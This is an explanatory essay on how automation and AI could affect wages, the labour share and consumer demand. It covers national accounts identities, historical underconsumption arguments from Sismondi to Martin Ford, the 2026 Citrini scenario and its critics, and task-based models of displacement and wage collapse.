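# Wages, Basic Income and Consumer Demand under Automation

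## How wages turn into consumer spending

Automation is the use of machines and software to do tasks that people would otherwise do. Most public argument about it concerns jobs, but it could also affect consumer spending. Firms sell most of their output to households, and most working-age households pay for it with money they earn from work. If machines did much of that work, households might have less to spend just as firms became able to produce more. Economists disagree about whether such a shortage of buyers could last and how to remedy it. One proposed remedy is a basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement.

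A labour market assigns people to work and distributes claims on what the economy produces. Wages do both. A hospital short of nurses can offer higher pay to attract them from other employers, and the nurses spend that pay on things like food and rent. Automation can separate the two functions. When a hospital installs a machine that sorts pills, the work still gets done, but the income from it goes to the machine's owner. The functions are also separate in more ordinary cases. A retired nurse still receives income through a pension, and a daughter who looks after her father full time is doing unpaid work.

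### Following one dollar of sales

When a customer spends a dollar at a bakery, the bakery passes some of it to the miller and the power company, which divide their receipts in the same way. Eventually the whole dollar becomes somebody's income, apart from any part that pays for imports. A firm's value added is what it adds to the value of the materials it buys. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in American business outside farming received 52.8% of value added as pay and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate, 52.9%, was already the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*. So about 53 cents of the bakery dollar goes to pay and benefits. The other 47 cents covers profits, interest, rent, sales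 taxes and depreciation, which is the wear on ovens and buildings.

Suppose that taxes and social contributions take 13 of the 53 cents, leaving workers 40 cents of disposable income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, reports in *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) that American households saved 4.1% of their disposable income that month. At that rate, workers would spend about 38 of the 40 cents, nearly all on goods and services and a little on interest and on transfers such as money sent to relatives abroad.

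The remaining cents turn into spending less directly. Some of the profit goes to owners, meaning households that live mainly on profits, interest, rent and capital gains, and they spend part of it and save the rest. The bakery keeps some profit and may buy a new oven, which passes the money to the oven maker, or leave it in the bank. The government spends tax money on teachers' pay, roads and pensions.

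A dollar of income returns in full to firms as sales only if somebody spends all of it. Saving reduces spending, and borrowing to spend adds to it, as when a firm builds a warehouse on credit, a family buys a new house with a mortgage, or a government runs a deficit. If savers set aside more than borrowers want to spend, sales fall, and firms then cut output and pay.

If the bakery replaces some staff with machines, pay might fall by 10 cents and profit rise by 10 cents. The whole dollar still becomes income, but 10 cents of it now goes to owners instead of workers. Total spending changes only if owners spend a different share of the 10 cents than workers would have, or if the firm invests a different amount. People who speak loosely of automation "destroying" purchasing power overlook the income that moves to owners.

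### The spending identity

National accountants sum up the spending side of this circuit in one equation:

Y = C + I + G + NX

Y is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. C is consumer spending. I is investment, which covers buildings, equipment, software, new houses and changes in stocks of unsold goods. G is what the government buys, including the work of its own employees. Pensions and benefits count in C, when recipients spend them, rather than in G. NX is exports minus imports. The total on the right is close to aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's output.

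The equation is an identity, true because of how accountants define its terms. If the bakery bakes 1,000 loaves and sells 800, accountants count the other 200 as the bakery's investment in inventory. The two sides therefore match in both booms and depressions, so the equation can't show whether there are enough customers.

A second form of it will matter for arguments about saving. Let T be taxes minus benefits, so that private saving is S = Y − T − C. Substituting for Y gives

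S = I + (G − T) + NX

Private saving always equals investment plus the government's deficit plus net exports. Suppose households decide to save more while no firm or government plans to spend more. Interest rates might fall until firms borrow the extra saving and invest it. Or sales and incomes might shrink until households can no longer save as much as they planned. Both outcomes satisfy the identity, so which one occurs depends on how people and firms behave.

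When BEA calculates GDP, it counts an imported car in consumer spending (C) and then subtracts it as an import, so the two entries cancel. Some people misread the subtraction to mean that buying a foreign car makes the economy smaller.

Consumer spending (C) was 67.9% of GDP in the third quarter of 2025, the same share as in 2024. It ran at $21.1 trillion a year, out of a GDP of $31.1 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly financial accounts (2026). News reports round the share up, which makes C easy to overstate. *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), for example, gives it as "about 70%" of economic activity. By the third quarter of 2026, spending had grown to $22.3 trillion a year, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) from FRED, the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

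A high consumption share of GDP does not show that consumption causes growth, or that a higher share would bring more. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), the US share rose from 74% in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, because investment fell even faster than consumption during the Depression. The share fell from 62.7% in 1941 to between 53% and 54% in 1942, while war production pushed output up. In recent years, household consumption has been a little over half of GDP in Germany and about two-fifths in China, and China's economy has grown faster than America's for decades.

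Growth statistics can be misread in the same way. FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) lists consumption as contributing 1.80 percentage points to US growth in 2025. A contribution is roughly a component's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If a wave of factory building led firms to hire, and the new employees spent their wages, the accounts would count that spending under consumption even though the factory building had led to it. Consumer spending and GDP can also grow at different rates from quarter to quarter. Wiseman reported in August 2026 that growth in consumer spending rose from an estimated 0.5% annual rate in the first quarter to 3.4% in the second, while GDP growth slowed from 2.1% to 1.5%. BEA has since raised the second-quarter GDP figure to 2.2%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put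 third-quarter GDP growth at 4.3% and attributed the acceleration mainly to investment and government spending.

Consumers still matter, because a firm that expects no customers has little reason to build a factory. That link from expected sales to investment is a claim about how firms behave, and it needs its own evidence.

### Where households' money comes from

Personal income is BEA's total for what people receive from work, land and capital, plus net transfers such as pensions and benefits. It was $26.1 trillion in 2025 (FRED, *Personal income*, 2026). Wages and salaries were $13.0 trillion (FRED, *Gross domestic income*, 2026), or 49.7% of the total. In 2021, when the US government was still sending out large pandemic relief payments, the share was 47.9%.

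Half is a low estimate of what work brings in, because employers also pay for health insurance and pensions. All pay and benefits together came to $15.0 trillion in 2024, in FRED's *National income* (2025), which is about 60% of that year's personal income. In round numbers for recent years, government benefits add somewhat under a fifth, and interest and dividends about a sixth. Most of what remains goes to people who run their own businesses and to landlords. (These parts add up to more than 100%, since BEA subtracts social insurance contributions before it reaches the total.)

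Americans get most of their spending money from wages, but a large minority of it comes from other sources. Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme, pays about 70 million people, and a typical retired worker gets around $2,000 a month. Much of the rest of the benefit total comes as medical care through the public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid, so recipients cannot spend it on rent. When personal income rose by $201.8 billion in October 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis attributed the rise mainly to pay, government benefits and income from assets.

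The accounts also understate how many people live on something other than current wages. BEA counts private pension contributions and returns as income when they accrue, so it does not count the later withdrawals. It also leaves out capital gains. A retired couple living on savings therefore appears to spend more than it earns, which lowers the measured national saving rate. Some non-wage income still depends on wages, though, because a tax on wages funds most of Social Security.

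### Why measures of the labour share differ

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share is the rest. Published estimates of the labour share vary considerably. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts the capital share at around 30–40% historically, which leaves 60–70% for labour. This is well above the BLS figure of 52.8%, mostly because of differences in definition.

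| What counts as labour income | Divided by | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, with an estimate for the self-employed | Value added in nonfarm business | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employees' pay and benefits | GDP | 51% (2024) |
| Employees' pay and benefits | GDP minus depreciation | about 61% (2024) |

Depreciation makes the largest difference here. US net national product, which is output after allowing for worn-out capital, was $26.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or about 84% of GDP, according to FRED's *Net national product* (2026). Pay is therefore a larger share of net product than of GDP. There are good reasons to use the net measure for questions about spending, since money used to replace worn-out equipment isn't available for consumption. The choice between net and gross measures matters more as firms put more of their capital into equipment that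 wears out or goes out of date quickly, such as computers.

Self-employed income is harder to classify. A dentist who owns a practice earns one sum that is partly pay for treating patients and partly a return on the equipment and building, and no record separates the two. Income of this kind is roughly 7% of US GDP. Counting all of it as labour income would raise the 51% in the table to about 58%.

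The labour share also depends on which output is counted. The BLS figure for nonfarm business excludes government. Accountants value government output largely at the cost of paying its staff, so leaving it out lowers the labour share. GDP includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which generates almost no pay for workers and so lowers any labour share calculated as a fraction of GDP.

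BLS also publishes its measure as an index, with 2017 set at 100. Poleg, in *Labor share of output, nonfarm business*, warns against reading the index as the percentage of GDP that goes to pay. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts the index at 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 95.3 a year earlier. Scaling the second quarter's labour share of 52.8% by the change in the index gives about 52.4% for the third. Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the share dropped from 60% to 50%, total pay would still increase as long as output grew by more than a fifth.

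### Four terms for changes in spending

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. A household that gets a $100 bonus and spends $60 of it has a marginal propensity to consume of 0.6. Economists cannot calculate this number directly from the national accounts. Households as a whole spend about 96 cents of each dollar of disposable income, but that average includes income they were expecting as well as extra income. Comparing changes in income and spending over a single month is no better, because people often spend new income months after it arrives. In October 2026, for example, disposable income rose by $200.5 billion and consumer spending by only $63.8 billion. Poorer households usually spend more of an extra dollar than richer ones.

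The multiplier is the total change in output that follows from one extra dollar of spending. If every household spends 60 cents of each extra dollar, and each dollar of sales becomes a dollar of household income, then the first dollar leads to 60 cents of further sales, then 36 cents, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Real multipliers are smaller. With a 25% income tax and a tenth of consumer spending going on imports, each round of spending is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.405 times the one before, and the multiplier drops to about 1.7. Profits that firms hold back reduce it further.

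The sum is also right only if firms can produce whatever people order. That depends on potential output, which is what an economy can produce when its workers and machines are fully used. A bakery with ovens and staff for 1,000 loaves a day that sells 800 is 200 loaves below its potential, so it can bake more if more customers come. Once it sells all 1,000, overtime may raise output for a while, but extra customers mostly push up the price of bread.

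A basic income is a payment to every resident, whatever work they do and whether or not they work, such as $500 a month. Social Security is not a basic income because it depends on age or disability and on a record of work, and unemployment insurance is not one because the payments stop when the recipient finds a job. The effect of a basic income on production depends on how much of the money people spend, how many further rounds of sales follow, and how far the economy is below its potential when the payments begin.

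## The argument that automation removes its own customers

Since most households pay for what they buy out of wages, firms that replace workers with machines could also be shrinking their own market. Writers have made this argument in various forms since the early nineteenth century. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mass production needs a mass of buyers.
2. Most buyers live on wages.
3. Automation will cut the total that workers earn.
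4. Other spending will not rise enough by itself to fill the gap.
5. So income must reach consumers by some route other than wages, or firms will be unable to sell much of what they can make.

Consumers' dependence on wages is well documented, at least for the United States, where pay and benefits make up about 60% of personal income. Makers of bread and family cars clearly need many buyers, but it is less clear that a whole economy does, since it can also sell to rich households, governments and firms that want equipment. An economy with few prosperous workers might build fewer cars and more yachts and data centres.

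The claim that automation will cut total pay is a forecast. A falling labour share does not establish it, because total pay can still rise. A weaker version of the argument requires only that pay grow more slowly than potential output, since buyers other than workers must then purchase a growing share of what firms can make.

Economists argue most about whether other spending would replace the spending lost when wages fall. Money that a firm saves on wages goes to its owners, its suppliers or, through lower prices, its customers, and any of them may spend it. A central bank can also cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. The argument doesn't support basic income in particular, because wider share ownership or employment subsidies would also get money to consumers. Many people favour a basic income as a remedy for poverty without accepting this argument.

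An individual employer has little reason to consider the problem, since its staff buy only a tiny part of what it sells. Unpopular Front, a political newsletter, traces this point to John Maynard Keynes: a wage is a cost to the firm that pays it and income to the customers of other firms, so a pay cut that helps one firm can hurt all of them if every firm cuts pay.

### Gluts and machines, 1819–1821

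The Genevan economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi connected machines, wages and sales in *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819). He argued that competition drives manufacturers to install machines and hold down pay, so output grows while the workers who might have bought it become poorer. He mocked the English economist David Ricardo, who had seemed indifferent to how many people a nation employed, by imagining a king alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all of England's work. Sismondi wanted governments to slow the pace of change and employers to support their workers through sickness and unemployment, but he did not propose cash payments.

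In *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), Thomas Robert Malthus argued that if the wealthy save and invest too much of their income, an economy will be able to produce more than people will buy. He concluded that a country needs people who consume without producing goods for sale, such as landowners, servants and officials. He expected much of this spending to come from people who were already comfortable.

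The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say replied that people produce in order to buy, so production generates the income used to buy what is produced. In his view, an economy can produce too much of one good, such as hats, but not too much of everything. His claim depends on savings turning into investment.

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles*, in which he changed his mind and concluded that machinery could injure workers as a class. In his example, a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on labour has half his workers spend one year building a machine. Afterwards he has only £5,500 a year to spend on labour, while his profit is still £2,000. Ricardo still agreed with Say that total demand would not fall short. Someone today could likewise expect automation to cut wages but doubt that it will leave goods unsold.

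### Douglas and the "A + B" theorem

C. H. Douglas, a British engineer, thought that the shortage of buyers was permanent and not caused by machines in particular. In books he published from 1920 onwards, he divided each firm's payments into two groups. Group A is payments to individuals as wages, salaries and dividends, and group B is payments to other organisations for things such as materials and bank charges. Prices have to cover A + B, but individuals receive only A, so he concluded that they can never buy everything for sale.

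Take a bakery that sells $1,000 of bread a week. It pays $400 to its staff and owners and $600 to a mill for flour. On Douglas's reasoning, the public has $400 with which to buy $1,000 of bread. The figures for the bakery's suppliers show what he left out:

| Firm | Weekly sales | A: paid to individuals | B: paid to other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $350 | $350 | $0 |
| Mill | $600 | $250 | $350 |
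| Bakery | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |
| All three | | $1,000 | $950 |

The bakery's B payment becomes the mill's revenue, and the mill pays it out to its staff and owners and to the farm. Across the chain, individuals receive exactly the $1,000 that the bread costs. Douglas's supposed gap comes from looking at one firm at a time.

His defenders answered that the farm paid its workers months ago and that they have already spent the money. But while the bakery sells this week's bread, the farm is paying people to grow next year's wheat. As long as production continues at the same rate, $1,000 reaches individuals every week.

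Incomes can fall short of prices if firms collect money and do not pass it on. If the bakery sets aside $100 of its sales for wear on its ovens, and leaves that money in the bank instead of buying a new oven, incomes fall $100 short of the price of the bread unless another firm invests more or households draw on savings. Keynes argued in *The General Theory* (1936) that Douglas would have been closer to the truth if he had counted only the allowances that firms were not currently spending on replacements, and that even these could be offset by spending elsewhere.

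Douglas's remedy has lasted better than his theorem. He proposed paying every citizen a national dividend out of newly created money, together with subsidies to hold down prices. In 1935 voters in the Canadian province of Alberta elected a Social Credit government whose leader, William Aberhart, had promised dividends of $25 a month. The dividends never came, and in 1937 some of his own legislators revolted over it.

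### Computers enter the argument

In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its members expected computers combined with self-regulating machines to give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less labour. They argued that if jobs remained the main way of distributing the right to consume, a lack of buyers would hold back production. They asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right. The committee based its case for an unconditional income on automation, whereas Douglas had wanted to correct a flaw in accounting and credit.

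Its timing was poor, as average American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. In 1966, a federal commission on automation attributed the earlier unemployment mainly to total demand growing too slowly, which ordinary tax and spending policy could fix.

In "The Distribution of Work and Income" (1982), the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief imagined people suddenly back in Paradise, with every good provided and no work to do. Nobody would earn a wage, so without a new way of distributing income everyone would starve amid plenty. The example shows that wages cannot distribute output in an economy without work, but not that any real economy is close to that state. It also leaves out the owners of the machines, who would not starve. A year later Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role the tractor had first reduced and then eliminated.

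Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, brought the argument to general readers. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he pictured the mass market as a tunnel of moving lights, each representing a consumer, with its brightness showing that person's purchasing power. Businesses along the walls earn money when lights touch them. As automation spreads, more lights dim or go out, and eventually the businesses that automated lose sales too. Ford proposed taxing firms to recover some of the wages they no longer paid and distributing the money as income, with larger payments for people who studied or did other useful things. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), he argued for a basic income and described consumer markets as a renewable resource that firms could exhaust. He added to Leontief's argument an account of how demand weakens gradually, long before work disappears, because each firm has its own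 good reasons to automate. Neither book contains a tested model of how much spending would fall.

### The Citrini scenario of February 2026

The argument reached Wall Street on 22 February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo written as if in June 2028. The memo is known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", but the heading inside is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). Citrini describes it in the preface as a scenario, not a forecast, and says it is certain that some of the events won't happen.

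The imagined sequence begins when AI tools can write software well enough for companies to threaten to build their own instead of renewing contracts. Software suppliers lose pricing power and lay people off. They also sell fewer licences, because a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its seats. Through 2026 this looks like good news, as profits rise, share prices climb and firms put the savings into more AI. One illustrative company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million.

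In Citrini's scenario, consumer spending then weakens. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and thousands like her push down pay in the jobs they move into. Citrini estimates that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and weaker sales push firms to automate further.

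Debt makes the downturn worse. Software companies default on loans from private funds, partly financed with life insurance customers' money, and a financial crash follows in November 2027. Well-paid borrowers start to struggle with their mortgages, in a $13 trillion market. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak, and the labour share has dropped to 46%, from 56% in 2024. Federal tax receipts are 12% below projections just as more people need help, and Congress is arguing over transfers that a tax on AI computing would partly fund.

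Citrini uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Taken literally, this is impossible, since all output in the accounts is also somebody's income. A more careful version would be that the income goes to people and firms that spend less of it. In the illustrative company, workers lose $30 million, half of which goes to AI suppliers and half to profit. If the workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 60, total spending falls by $9 million before any multiplier.

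Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, disputed this link. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he argued that the scenario requires labour income to collapse and owners to spend none of their gains, whereas profits get reinvested, distributed, taxed or spent. He overstated what the scenario requires, because, as the example shows, a smaller difference in spending between workers and owners would be enough to lower demand. However, the size of the fall depends on that difference, which Citrini never estimates. Flight also expected automation to slow itself down, because replacing office workers en masse would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

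The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepted that displaced workers would cut their spending but expected lower prices to raise everyone else's real income and spending. The one exception he saw was that displaced workers with heavy debts might have to cut their spending by more than everyone else increased theirs. Krugman saw no evidence of this, but Citrini's story about mortgages and private loans relies on it.

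Another objection is that the process does have a brake. Johnson (2026) argued in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* that firms invest for expected returns, so collapsing sales would stop them from expanding AI. Citrini answers that AI spending replaces payroll, so it appeals even to a shrinking firm. That is plausible for a company buying a subscription, but less so for the builders of data centres, who need years of future revenue to recover their costs. Citrini's scenario still has them spending $150–200 billion a quarter during the slump.

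On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). President Trump had also just announced a rise in his temporary tariffs from 10% to 15%, which gave share prices another reason to fall. Companies in the scenario fell further. Ryan Vlastelica and Brody Ford reported in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell at least 6%, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard 4% or more. IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000, after the AI company Anthropic said that its coding tool could help modernise an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines.

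The sell-off is weak evidence about consumer demand, since investors had reason to fear for these companies' business models even if total spending held up. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance experts on a related question, whether an AI productivity boom would substantially lower the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

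Strong growth in 2026 does not refute the scenario either, because Citrini also has output booming that year and the recession arriving in 2027.

Ford restated his case twice in the second half of 2026. In an August article in the magazine In These Times, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, he predicted that AI would make a new social contract inevitable. He cited Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work and values the opportunity at the roughly $18 trillion a year that it says American workers earn. (Pay and benefits were nearer $15 trillion in 2024, according to the national accounts.) In November, he told Al Jazeera that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else will have to sustain demand (Mureithi 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). Few economists would object to that claim, but they disagree about whether jobs will stop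 providing that purchasing power.

### The argument from past automation

The record of the past two centuries is the main reason to doubt that condition. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this case in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (May 2026). He accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that when a machine makes something cheaper, people have money left over to spend on other things, and making those things takes workers. Total pay therefore recovers, and the predicted shortage of customers never develops.

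Lichtenberg (2026) sets out George's examples in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. Mechanisation removed farm jobs equal to about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century, yet farm output nearly tripled and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. As spreadsheets came into use, the number of bookkeepers fell by about 1 million and the number of financial analysts rose by about 1.5 million. Keynes predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to buy more instead of working that much less. The pattern has held across very different technologies. Writers from Sismondi to the 1964 committee predicted that buyers would run out, and they were wrong about total demand over the following decades.

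George also cites recent surveys for a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. Stanford researchers, however, found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI companies and has an interest in calming the public, but that doesn't change the employment figures.

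But the recovery can take decades. The economic historian Robert Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for the decades of British industrialisation when output per head rose and wages stagnated. He estimates that output per worker grew 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew only 12%. Sismondi was writing during the pause, but it also counts against his argument, because British industry kept expanding for decades while most of its gains went to owners.

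People who think AI is different can accept all of these examples. Farm workers found factory jobs because a tractor could not work in a factory. Endless human wants mean there will always be more to do, but employers might not hire people to do it. Citrini notes that every new job in the past needed a human, and that an AI able to improve at the tasks people would move into breaks this pattern. The economist Anton Korinek told *The New York Times* that if the effort to build general AI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". New technology also increased demand for horses at first. Nineteenth-century railways created more haulage to and from stations, and American horse numbers kept rising until engines could do that work as well. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote for a share of what they produce, but they would not receive that income as wages.

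Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reduces the dispute to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs will appear and how quickly. Evidence on AI's abilities is changing fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the results are at least as good as a professional's. Lichtenberg's May article cited the best systems' score of 2.5% as a reason to expect slow change. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The employment studies that George relies on mostly describe the period before that jump. However, the index covers only freelance projects done on a computer, which excludes paid work such as nursing and plumbing.

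Many new jobs could also appear and still leave workers short of money. If a machine can do a new task for $5 an hour and firms can get as many machines as they want, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it.

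## How automation changes what workers are paid

That ceiling applies only to work that a machine can do. Most jobs also include tasks that machines do badly, and these can become more valuable as machines get cheaper. A builder with a digger moves far more earth than one with a shovel, and can earn more for it. Whether wages can remain most households' main source of income therefore depends on how much work automation leaves to people and how much it adds to output.

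### Tasks and the automation frontier

Economists usually study how automation affects wages with a model of tasks instead of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting, transport and sales. The tasks can be placed on a line from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate on the left. Machines do every task up to a point J, the automation frontier, and people do the rest.

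In the simplest version, each task takes a fixed share of total spending, whatever it costs. If Y is output, the owners of the machines receive JY and workers receive (1 − J)Y. The labour share is then 1 − J, and dividing workers' income by the number of workers, L, gives the average wage:

W = (1 − J) × Y / L

Suppose the share of tasks that are automated, J, is 0.40, so the labour share is 60%. New software then automates another 3% of tasks, raising J to 0.43. The labour share falls to 57%, a 5% drop, so the average wage also falls by 5% if output does not grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "displacement" for machines taking over tasks from workers.

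Firms buy the software because it saves money, so output normally grows too. If output grows by 10% while workers' share of income falls to 95% of its previous level, the average wage rises by about 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). The average wage stays the same if output grows by about 5.3% (1/0.95 − 1).

Output grows more when the machines are much cheaper than the workers they replace. With a fixed workforce and a fixed stock of machines, output in this simple version grows by roughly the share of tasks newly automated times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the workers' cost to the machines' cost. If the machines do their 3% of tasks at half the workers' cost, output rises by 0.03 × ln 2, or 2.1%, and the average wage falls by 3%. The average wage would stay the same if the workers cost about five and a half times as much as the machines, and would rise by about 9% if they cost a hundred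 times as much.

For this reason Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so technologies", which are only slightly better than the people they replace, than about highly productive machines. Their example is automated customer service, which took work from human agents but probably saved little because the service was poor. They also expect automation to be better for wages where workers are scarce and expensive, since replacing them saves more. This might explain why robots seem to have had better effects on workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

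Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Nineteenth-century industry needed engineers, conductors and managers, and computers later needed programmers and database designers. Without such new tasks, displacement would have shrunk the labour share steadily since the Industrial Revolution. In the model, each new task joins the right-hand end of the line and an old, automated one drops off the left. The labour share becomes N − J, where N starts at 1 and rises as new tasks arrive. If N rises to 1.03 while J rises to 0.43, the labour share is back at 60%, and wages grow as fast as output per worker.

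These changes can combine, as they did in the nineteenth-century United States. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Meanwhile, activity moved into industry, where the labour share was higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Demand for labour increased across the economy.

### Estimates for the United States since 1947

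Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how much each effect contributed to growth in total private-sector pay per head of population. This measure depends on both how many people work and how much they earn.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Contribution of output per head | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Contribution of displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
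| Contribution of reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

Until 1987, new tasks for workers made up for almost all the work lost to automation. After that, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly, which together reduced demand for labour by about 10% over thirty years. Yet weaker growth in output explains nearly three-quarters of the slowdown in pay. Total pay per head has hardly grown since 2000, so much of the weakness in pay in these decades came from machines that took over work without making the economy much richer.

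Estimates of displacement are indirect because nobody records which tasks pass from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo started from the change in each industry's labour share and removed the part that changes in wages and machine costs would explain. They counted a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement. They checked the results against separate measures of automation, but changes with other causes can still be mistaken for automation. For example, firms that gain the power to charge higher prices also pay a smaller share of their income in wages.

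Reinstatement is even harder to measure. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. In their data, titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4% of work in 2000. An earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, based on different catalogues of occupations, shows the opposite trend, with new work falling from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

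In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share falls as AI spreads, then levels off at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on an assumption about how many new tasks people will get to do, which past data cannot establish for AI.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that truly new tasks exist. They break work into tiny steps and argue that new jobs only recombine existing steps. A "prompt engineer", for example, decides what result to aim for, writes instructions, reads the output and chooses whether to try again, all of which people did before AI systems existed. If machines could do every step, they could also do the new job as soon as it appeared.

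### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

The simple version of the task model fixes each task's share of spending. If tasks are harder to swap for one another than this assumes, a scarce task takes a growing share. Suppose that machines bake bread, drivers deliver it, and a 10% rise in the relative cost of delivery leads firms to use only 5% less of it relative to baking. If the machines and the drivers start with equal shares of income and the machines then double their output, total output rises by a third. The drivers' share of income rises from a half to two-thirds, and their pay rises by 78%. Even if the machines could bake unlimited bread, total output would only double, because drivers would still have to deliver it.

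In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They estimate that since 1950 the productivity of American machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060. Until machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that people do limit output, and the scarcity of that work can support pay.

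The numbers are preliminary. The authors asked an AI research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they describe this part of their method as "heroic". Their optimism about pay also depends on enough human tasks remaining to occupy everyone who wants to work.

Korinek and Suh examine what happens when those tasks run short. Like Jones and Tonetti, they assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and automation moves up the ranking as computing improves. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. People stay scarce, and earn more than a machine would, as long as the automated share of tasks is below K / (K + L), where K is machine capacity and L is human capacity. If the two are equal, the limit is 50%. If machine capacity is ten times human capacity, it is 91%. Beyond the limit, some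 people compete with machines at the same tasks, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

As automation spreads, wages can switch suddenly from rising to falling, and the rise gives no reason to expect the fall. In an example with ten times as much machine capacity and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks. They start to drop when machines do around 83%, and eventually fall by about 85%.

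Building more machines raises the limit, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise at about 2% a year, along with output |
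| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

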